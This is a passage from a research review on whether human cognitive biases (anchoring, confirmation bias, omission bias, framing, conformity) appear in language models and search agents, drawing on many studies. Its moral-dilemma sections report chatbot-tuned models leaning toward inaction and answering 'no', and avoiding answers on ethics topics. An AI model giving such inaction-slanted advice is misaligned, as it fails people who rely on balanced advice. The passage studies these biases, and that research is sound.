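Qwen3-Next's persistence may therefore have little to do with the effort it had already invested. A history of searches about one set of names makes further searches about those names more likely, much as an earlier answer may set a precedent in the persuasion experiments on commitment. The persistence may also be partly reasonable, because the agent had no indication that its searches were leading nowhere, whereas people in sunk-cost experiments usually know that their investment has gone badly.

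### Where in the search the errors arise

Document order affected nine of the ten models when they had to search, but only Qwen3-Next when they were given all the evidence. One reason is that the evidence differed. The first page of search results had one document for each answer, and an agent had only three tool calls to search and read. The full set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so a model could follow the majority. An agent that takes the first of two equally credible documents is breaking a tie, which is less serious than ignoring good evidence. GLM-5 usually declined to choose, which is arguably better.

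Document order also affected the models at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 runs and in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Reading more would probably help Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol needs a better way of weighing what it has read.

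The effect of a user's wrong guess also varies by model. GPT-5.6 Luna first went wrong at the search stage. The share of its queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%, and because the search tool matched keywords, it mostly returned documents about that name. Opposing evidence appeared in 20.5% of runs with a guess, compared with 76% without one. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but opened it much less often than it did without a guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but were still less accurate. Three other Claude models showed no detectable effect.

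Human research on confirmation bias would lead a tester to try this prompt, but that research wouldn't show which models are vulnerable or whether to fix the search, the reading or the final judgement. Xiao and Yu point out that the experiment doesn't separate confirmation bias from sycophancy or trust in the user.

### Do human remedies work on models?

Psychologists have tested ways to reduce these biases, and each remedy that works in people implies a prediction about models. One remedy is to average several guesses. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either one, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging cancels out the random part of each error but can't remove an error that all the guesses share. If an anchor raises five estimates by 100 each,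 it raises their average by 100 too.

Jhang asked models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. This changed the index for random numbers by less than 0.06 in the four rows where it was already reliably low. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the margin of error is too wide to count this as an improvement. Jhang also planned 45 statistical tests in advance, covering anchoring and four other kinds of judgement. Only one found an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. When a prompt reported that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, using five estimates raised gpt-oss-120b's average error from 7 to 18 percentage points.

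A follow-up with Qwen3-8B and three models that were not in the main study helps explain the failure. On problems that require combining a base rate with new evidence, the average error was 5.1 points for a single answer, 7.8 for several estimates without weights and 10.5 for several with weights. Replacing the weighted average with a simple average of the same estimates made almost no difference, so the extra error came from the request itself, not from how the estimates were averaged. A short written calculation reduced the error to 0.8. Jhang notes that the estimates in one reply depend on each other, unlike human guesses made weeks apart. Asking for each estimate in a separate conversation would be a fairer test of the human method.

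People who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and this hindsight bias usually persists even when researchers ask them to disregard the outcome. Jhang gave models an outcome and asked them to reconstruct the probability they would have given beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about 46 points above its real forecasts. With an instruction to set the outcome aside, they were 2 points below. Without that instruction, the model may have taken the question to be about what had happened. Still, a tester who relied on the human finding would have dismissed an instruction that worked for this model.

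Knowing about anchoring doesn't protect people from it, and models seem similar. In the price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), buyers that knew the seller was using an anchor lost less than uninformed buyers, but the anchor still affected them. General warnings can also lower accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on three older models. The prompts made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options but slightly lowered accuracy on judgement tasks, which included anchoring and sunk cost.

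Considering the opposite is a more promising remedy. In people, looking for reasons why an anchor might be wrong reduces its effect. Xiao and Yu told search agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 30 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, 40 in GPT-5.6 Sol, 23 in Qwen3-Next and 30 in GLM-5. GLM-5 improved even though it opened opposing documents barely more often than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. These tests were exploratory, but they suggest that the remedy is worth trying and that developers have to check it on each model.

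### Does slow thinking correct fast intuition?

Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It attributes many biases to System 1 and holds that people can use System 2 to notice and override them. Hagendorff and colleagues applied this idea to their puzzles, such as those about bat colonies, and argued that written reasoning served as a System 2 for the models. But the ChatGPT models solved most of the puzzles without writing out their reasoning.

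If the theory is right about reasoning in models, more reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction with 12,350 calls to seven models from four families. The 30 problems, five for each of six biases, came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. In the anchoring problems, the control prompt asks for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale, and the test prompt first asks whether the answer is above or below a given number.

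Kraishan's score is the shift between the two prompts divided by the length of the scale, so a score of +0.163 for anchoring means the anchor moved answers by about 1.6 steps out of 10. Unlike an anchoring index, the score doesn't account for how far away the anchor was.

| Bias | Average score (positive = human direction) | Reliable with five problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
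| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No, though all seven models leaned this way |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No, though all seven models leaned this way |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | No, though all seven models leaned this way |
| Availability (judging frequency by what comes to mind) | −0.035 | No, and one model leaned the other way |

Kraishan tested each bias with only five problems, which is a serious limit. Each model answered each prompt ten times, which shows how it treats that problem but not how it would treat others that test the same bias. Results varied so much across the five loss-aversion problems that the interval for this bias runs from −0.914 to +0.031. The negative signs are also uncertain, because the order of subtraction may explain the negative sign for framing, and Kraishan used the same formula for every bias.

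Of the six, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action) is the closest to sunk cost. Its score is small and, if anything, opposite to the predicted direction, whereas most of Xiao and Yu's agents kept following a false trail to some extent. This may be because a written problem says explicitly that an investment has failed, and models were trained on many warnings about that situation. An agent's search history contains no such cue.

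The main result doesn't depend on the signs of the shifts, because it compares only their sizes. Reasoning models shifted slightly more than their conversational counterparts, by 0.031 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The interval includes zero, so Kraishan doesn't claim that reasoning makes bias worse, but it is consistent with at most a very small average benefit from reasoning.

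Kraishan then measured how much each model had reasoned, since asking for more reasoning didn't always produce it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more as the limit rose, from nothing to an average of 620 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 whatever the limit. Bias didn't reliably fall with more reasoning in any of the four models. The result covers only fairly short reasoning, and only Claude allows a comparison across gradually increasing amounts of it.

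By contrast, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five problems. The reduction was about 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant.

Other studies do find a benefit from reasoning. In the negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, the reasoning model QwQ resisted the seller's anchor better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. That comparison includes the effect of QwQ's extra training, whereas Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off within the same model, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Jhang's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash come closer to isolating reasoning than the QwQ comparison does. The index for "reliable" numbers dropped from 0.22 to 0.01 with more reasoning, although Jhang did not plan this as a test and ran some of the high-reasoning trials later.

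Reasoning may help mainly when a model can work out or recall an answer to compare with its first impression, which would help explain these results. The bat colony problem, Jhang's factual questions and the base-rate problems all have such an answer. A manager's estimate in one of the benchmark's scenarios usually doesn't, so a model can reason for several paragraphs and still find no grounds for discounting the anchor. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by giving the same model anchored questions with and without computable answers and varying how long it reasons about each.

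### When thinking makes answers worse

Psychologists also know of tasks on which deliberation worsens people's performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu and colleagues used six of these tasks to test whether chain-of-thought (written step-by-step reasoning) would harm models' performance too. They predicted that it would only if thinking harms people's performance on the task and the limitation responsible also applies to models.

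Both conditions seemed to hold for three of the tasks, and models did clearly worse on these when they reasoned:

- Hidden grammars: people see strings of letters that follow an unstated rule and then judge new strings. They do worse if they try to put the rule into words. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answered directly.
- Faces: describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it, because words leave out the details that distinguish it. Models that process images also got worse when they reasoned in text.
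- Exceptions: people who explain their answers look for general rules, so they take longer to learn labels that break the rule. GPT-4o needed several times as many rounds of practice when it reasoned.

Reasoning had mixed effects in the other three tasks. In one, participants choose between apartments with long lists of features. Deliberation makes people choose worse because they can't keep all the features in mind, but a model has the full list in its prompt. In another, participants judge how far a glass can be tilted before the water spills. People do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it, and a language model has no experience of tilting a glass to draw on. In the last, participants try to explain how two statements could both be true, then judge whether they contradict each other.

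This prediction is more useful than "thinking harms models where it harms people", which would have been right about half the time. It depends on why the human effect occurs and whether the same cause is present in the model. Its weakness is that researchers can disagree about whether the cause is present until they see the results. Language models, like people, reason in words, so it is easy to see why a rule that is hard to put into words would cause them trouble. It is harder to say in advance whether explaining away a contradiction should mislead a model.

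Later work confirms that more reasoning can make models' answers worse, but hasn't tested whether human limitations predict when it will. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, longer thinking helped models recognise what a speaker meant but hurt them on some questions about physics and the scope of a phrase, where their first answer was sometimes right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

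Longer reasoning is also correlated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what somebody else believes or wants. Hard questions may contribute to both, but length itself is probably part of the cause, because *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the harm. Models also often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them, and did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option.

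Jhang's data include a failure that a list of human failures might not have suggested. When a prompt reported that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 94% on average with low reasoning and 76% with high reasoning. The question repeated the wording of an earlier forecasting task, so with more reasoning the model may have interpreted it as asking how likely the event had been beforehand.

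## Inaction and the answer "no" in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers can't count a model's mistakes on them as they can on factual questions. They can still check whether a model's judgement changes when nothing morally relevant has changed. In a well-documented example from psychology, people judge doing something differently from letting it happen.

### Omission bias

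Suppose a disease will kill ten of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent those deaths but kill five. Some people would refuse the vaccine because they would feel more responsible for the five deaths than for the ten. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the risk was ambiguous.

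The best-known moral dilemmas measure this bias poorly. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* points out that saving more people in such problems always requires an action. Someone who leaves the lever alone may be obeying a rule against killing or may prefer not to act.

### People and four models

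In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, June 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in three studies and looked for the source of the models' biases in a fourth. They asked the models either to advise somebody or to answer as a person would.

In the first study, a representative US sample of 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as ones about assisted suicide, in which breaking a rule might do more good than following it (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so obedience to rules doesn't explain the preference.

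The other nine were collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these, but figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that this was largely the same preference for inaction. The models chose to help about half the time when helping required an action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

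In the preregistered second study, 474 people and the models answered reworded versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed omission bias, along with a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. People didn't share this tendency. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

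According to Dolan, the models also showed a strong omission bias in the everyday dilemmas, where people showed none. "Amplified" therefore describes the models' omission bias well only in some of the dilemmas.

### How rewording separates the two biases

404 Media illustrates the problem with a roommate who needs help while you are in an important meeting. There are two ways to ask what you should do:

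| Question | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting to help? | You act and help | You refrain and stay |
| Do you stay in the meeting? | You refrain and stay | You act and help |

A model with only an omission bias answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so its advice is the same both times. A model with only a "no" bias answers "no" to both, so it recommends staying in one case and leaving in the other.

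Real models can have both biases, and averaging across the two questions separates them. Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 60% of the time. It then recommends staying 90% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, an average of 65%, and its average rate of answering "no" is 75%. Compared with an even split, it leans 15 points towards inaction and 25 points towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would have seen 90% inaction and attributed all of it to omission bias.

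The remaining 15 points might just mean that the model gives the meeting more weight than the roommate. To check, researchers can change the starting point so that the roommate is already talking to you and the meeting hasn't begun. Helping the roommate then requires no action. If the model still recommends carrying on, which now means helping the roommate, it favors inaction rather than meetings.

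### Models with and without fine-tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been pretrained. Meta had trained the second further as a chatbot, and other researchers had trained the third, Centaur, on about ten million answers from people in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases.

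Centaur shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. Maximilian Maier, one of the three researchers, blames training models to behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should. If raters prefer cautious answers, for example, a model may learn to advise against acting.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications", but the comparison leaves room for doubt. All three versions belong to one model family, and chatbot training combines several methods that the comparison doesn't separate. A pretrained model may also lack a bias because it chooses almost at random, and so favours neither inaction nor "no". The result is relevant to a wider dispute about whether models' biases come from pretraining or post-training, but doesn't settle it.

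### The robustness objection

Other researchers doubt that asking a model to choose reveals much about its moral views. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They reproduced its results for Llama 2 almost exactly, but many of the preferences no longer held after the change of labels mentioned earlier.

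Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios didn't distribute the groups evenly between the labels. If "Case 1" spares the young more often than "Case 2", a model that always answers "Case 1" will appear to value the young. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several questions and seemed to choose at random. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

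Cheung and colleagues' design answers part of this objection. They reworded the questions on purpose and measured the effect, so a changed answer is a finding, not a hidden error. Averaging over both wordings also keeps a preference for "no" from being mistaken for a preference for inaction. The two biases appeared with different models, prompts and kinds of dilemma, which a quirk of one label would not explain.

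But the design doesn't show why a model answers "no". The model could favour the word itself or the last option in "answer yes or no", or it could tend to reject whatever the question proposes. A developer would need a different fix for each cause.

### The answer "no" outside moral questions

A tester relying on research about people would have expected the opposite bias. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cited an estimate of about 10% for this effect and tested five models for it, including GPT-4o. The test used questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition.

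Across all five models, 26% of the answers in English rejected the statement when the question offered two named options, and 52% did when the models had to answer "yes" or "no". Braun concludes that models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

Results for a third wording, "Do you disagree that …?", suggest that the models seem to have leaned towards disagreement rather than the word "no". With this wording, "no" means accepting the statement, which the models had done 74% of the time when choosing between named options. A preference for "no" should have raised that share, but they answered "no" only 32% of the time. They rejected the statement more often under both yes/no wordings than with named options, even when rejecting it required a "yes". Part of the shift may come from the baseline, because the question with named options always put the same option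 first. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

### Does the "no" bias persist?

In the models of 2026, the "no" bias is mostly much weaker, and in some it has disappeared. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. One set of questions asked whether the model approved of a choice, and the other whether it opposed it. The bias can then be written as

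score = (share of "yes" to "approve") + (share of "yes" to "oppose") − 1

A consistent model scores 0, because it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1.

Without reasoning, two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored −0.91 and −0.74, though both figures rest on fewer usable replies than planned. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08, GPT-5.4 mini +0.01 and Claude Sonnet 5 +0.07, but Claude Opus 5 still leaned towards "no" without reasoning. Reasoning moved Opus 5's score 0.28 closer to zero and Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer.

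Huang also varied which answer came first in the prompt. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91, and its position after "yes" accounted for the other −0.21. The score would have been about −0.49 if "no" had come first. When neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for either verdict, so the bias, at least in this model, had little to do with rejecting the proposal.

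A score near zero can hide a preference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored near zero in the ordinary comparison, but with neutral letters it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on the same scale. When Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", that preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results support the robustness objection for single yes-or-no questions, but not the stronger view that models have no stable moral judgements. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, the models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies. These decisions also correlated strongly (typically 0.87) with the models' ratings of how acceptable each course was.

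### Does omission bias persist?

The evidence on omission bias in newer models is less clear. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, your car has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for your word, and the model has to say whether you will tell them to proceed. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them, and the model has to say whether you will. If it answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

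The rate ranged from 6% in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% in a small Gemma model. It was 18% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% in GLM-4.6 and 12% in Grok 4.3. Ten of the 13 models answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both. Grok 4.3 was one of the three exceptions.

However, "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favored the word "no" would get the same result as one with an omission bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, said "no" to both questions in 18% of dilemmas and "yes" to both in 0.5%. The preference for the word "no" that it showed in Huang's experiment could explain this difference without any aversion to acting. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish the two explanations, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

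The ratings that Huang collected avoid this problem because they don't use "yes" or "no" answers. Five of the stories shared by all the models appear in both an action and an omission version, and Huang ranks the dilemmas by the models' average support for the choice that does more good overall. If the ratings strongly favoured inaction, the same version should rank higher in all five stories. Instead, the action version ranks higher in three and the omission version in two. The two versions are only one or two places apart in four stories and seven in the fifth. Five stories are few, and ranks don't show the size of the differences, but this suggests that at least some of the apparent omission bias in newer models comes from the yes-or-no format.

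One human moderator does seem to apply to models, which choose inaction more often when a case is unclear, as the people in Ritov and Baron's study did. Lee and colleagues had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas on which at least two of them consistently disagreed. Eight models said "no" to both versions in 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 12% of the ones left out. But Huang found that a model's bias toward a word is also strongest when the model is close to undecided, so this pattern doesn't show which of the two biases causes it.

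Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions on the same eight models, most of them small or from earlier generations:

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
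| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Arguing the opposite reduces anchoring in people and helped several of Xiao and Yu's search agents, but it made these models worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that a tentative first answer commits the model to inaction, and that the model then generates reasons for not acting. Step-by-step thinking removed the average lean towards "no", but the models still contradicted themselves in more than a quarter of the dilemmas, now about equally often in each direction.

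## Whether replications survive unfamiliar wording

In the moral dilemmas, swapping "approve" for "oppose" exposed a bias that a single wording would have hidden. Many of the replications in earlier sections have a related weakness because they reuse a well-known experiment or a close copy. A model trained on text about that experiment may give the expected answer only because the wording is familiar. To test this, researchers have rerun many human experiments, changed their wording and moved them to invented settings.

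### Repeating experiments by the hundred

The strongest evidence that human findings carry over broadly comes from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024). Cui, Li and Zhou took 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals and reran them on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In the original experiments, people had read different versions of an invented scenario and answered questions about it.

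Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions reappeared. A main effect is the overall difference one factor makes, such as whether a manager in the story apologises. In an interaction, that difference depends on something else, such as how serious the manager's mistake was. Interactions therefore correspond to moderators, so their lower rate suggests that human findings are a poorer guide on the fourth test than on the first two.

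Part of the drop may come from the human studies. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports an even wider gap: 76% of 111 main effects replicated, compared with 27% of interactions. It adds that interactions also replicate less often in people, because detecting them takes more statistical power.

The models did badly on the third test, effect size, producing effects two to three times as large as the human ones. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li Ning, who led the research, suggests that this is because the models' answers vary little within each condition. Human participants differ from one another, but repeated calls go to essentially the same model.

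This matters because standardised effect sizes divide the difference between two conditions by the spread of answers within them. Suppose that an apology raises ratings by 0.5 points in both people and a model. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's have one of 0.5, the effects are:

People: 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

Model: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

In this invented case, the apology moved both averages equally, but the model's effect size is three times as large, so an inflated effect size doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easier to sway.

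A small spread also makes small differences statistically significant. In experiments where people had shown no significant effect, the models showed one 68% to 83% of the time, about as often as they reproduced the effects that people did show. So finding that a factor makes no difference to people is little reason to skip it when testing a model. Where people do show an effect, the human result is useful mainly for predicting the direction of the model's effect.

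The replication rates also depended on how Li's team prompted the models. In early runs, the models sometimes misunderstood ordinary social concepts or gave identical answers every time, so the team added explanations and told the models to imitate varied participants. Even with these changes, the rates were significantly lower for experiments about race, gender and ethics, where the models tended to choose the ethically safe answer.

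Not every model inflates effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. After controlling for other factors, the labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. The labels shifted ratings in the same direction for people and all three models, but a tester could have learned which model would exaggerate the effect only by measuring it.

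### Small edits that change the meaning

Published experiments can't show whether a model would agree with people about something new. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that there is no reason to expect such agreement. A model learns from sequences of words, so it should respond plausibly to prompts that resemble its training text. But two prompts can have nearly the same words and very different meanings, and training on one doesn't guarantee a human-like response to the other. Schröder and colleagues therefore predicted that a small edit with a large effect on meaning would change people's judgements more than a model's.

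They tested this with 30 moral scenarios from a set on which GPT-3.5 had previously agreed with people almost perfectly. A total of 374 people rated either the original scenarios or edited ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. These are some of the averages:

| Original and edited scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
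| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.4 → +1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original scenarios. The correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 for the edited ones. The edits moved people's average ratings by 2.2 points, GPT-4o mini's by 0.4 and GPT-3.5's by 0.8. The average ratings of Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on human choices, moved by about 1.2 points.

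The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, Llama's and Centaur's ratings of the original and edited scenarios were not significantly more alike than people's. A separate analysis still found that the edits affected these two models differently from people. People also disagreed more about most of the edited scenarios, some of which are very odd, so their average rating is a less meaningful standard for those scenarios. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well distinguish shaving somebody from insulting them.

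Oh and Demberg found the opposite failure, in which new labels changed a model's choice although the meaning stayed the same. Lin cites research in which formatting changes alone, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A model can therefore be either more or less sensitive to a change in wording or format than people are.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

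Centaur should be a favourable case for human-like behaviour, because its makers built it to predict what people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out in words, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of those choices.

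They measured its accuracy by negative log-likelihood:

score = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice)

A perfect predictor would score 0. For participants left out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychological models designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to Centaur typically assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

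Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur learned something general about human behaviour, because it kept its advantage when the experiments changed. It still beat both alternatives when a task involved magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when people chose among three options instead of two. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training.

Critics reply that seeing a participant's earlier choices helped Centaur a great deal in predicting the next one. A model can often do this from patterns in those choices, without using any information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models once it could no longer see earlier choices.

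Liu and Ding went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by replacing the instructions with an order to choose "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. But the prompt still included participants' choices, which weren't always J, so a good model might reasonably predict that they would keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

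Centaur's makers had not responded to questions about this criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Liu and Ding didn't address the original paper's tests with new stories and tasks, which partly answer the criticism. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the wider programme "is not refuted", but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), the makers originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned this claim down when *Nature* published the paper.

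A harder test is to let Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People switch several rounds after such a change. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game, it switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, about when to explore an uncertain option, Binz and colleagues found human-like behaviour and Namazova and colleagues did not, though the two groups used different measures.

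Much smaller models can match Centaur's predictions. In one experiment that was not used in fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.42, the same as Centaur, and in another it scored 0.26 against Centaur's 0.46 (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026). The matching score is consistent with the critics' view that fairly simple patterns in people's choices account for much of Centaur's success, but doesn't prove it.

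Training on human choices also made little difference in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues. The edits changed Centaur's ratings only slightly more than the original Llama's. Centaur was trained on ten million human choices and still didn't react to a changed word as people do, so there is even less reason to assume that an ordinary assistant will.

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

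Schröder and colleagues changed the content of the scenarios. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied both the content and whether the prompt named the experiment. In half of the conditions, the prompt named it, for instance by telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and in the other half the prompt presented the same task as routine work. Bose also ran each task with its textbook content and with invented content of the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of lines, or made-up commodities instead of real quantities. The resulting benchmark, PsyAgentBench, contains 41,904 trials.

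The results below are for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Bose chose the human figures for comparison before collecting the data.

| Effect | People | Familiar content, unnamed | Familiar content, named | Invented content, unnamed | Invented content, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing gap (points) | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
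| Sunk-cost effect (points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B conformed and was susceptible to framing in the named, familiar version, but both effects almost disappeared without the names. It resisted anchoring in the familiar version, but anchoring became nearly total with invented content. A simple replication might have tested only the familiar version and missed these differences.

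**Conformity.** The 83% may have arisen because the model treated the name "conformity experiment" as an instruction, not because it remembered Asch's experiment. A model that was reproducing Asch's published result should have followed the group about a third of the time, and it shouldn't have conformed on 39% of trials with meaningless symbols. Anyone who reads that they are in a "conformity experiment" can guess what a typical participant does, and gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct answer before saying that it would follow the group. Asch didn't tell his participants what the experiment was about because people who knew would probably conform less.

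Naming the experiment had no effect by itself on two Llama models. When the prompt also described the model as somebody who values group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46% of trials with the familiar lines but only 4% with invented symbols. Recall explains this pattern better, but the two tasks weren't equally hard, since Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone.

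Bose suggests that some of the conformity other researchers have reported may come from models obeying a label. Labels can't explain all of it, because the unlabelled tests described earlier also found conformity, mostly on harder questions. All three of Bose's models ignored the group when the task was easy and unlabelled.

**Anchoring.** The name made almost no difference here. When gpt-oss-120B knew a quantity, the anchor had no effect on its median answer, but when the quantity was invented, its estimate was close to the anchor. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the anchor was then the only information available. People are partly swayed even when they know something about the answer. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be needed to find out whether it ever behaves like this, and Bose hasn't tested any.

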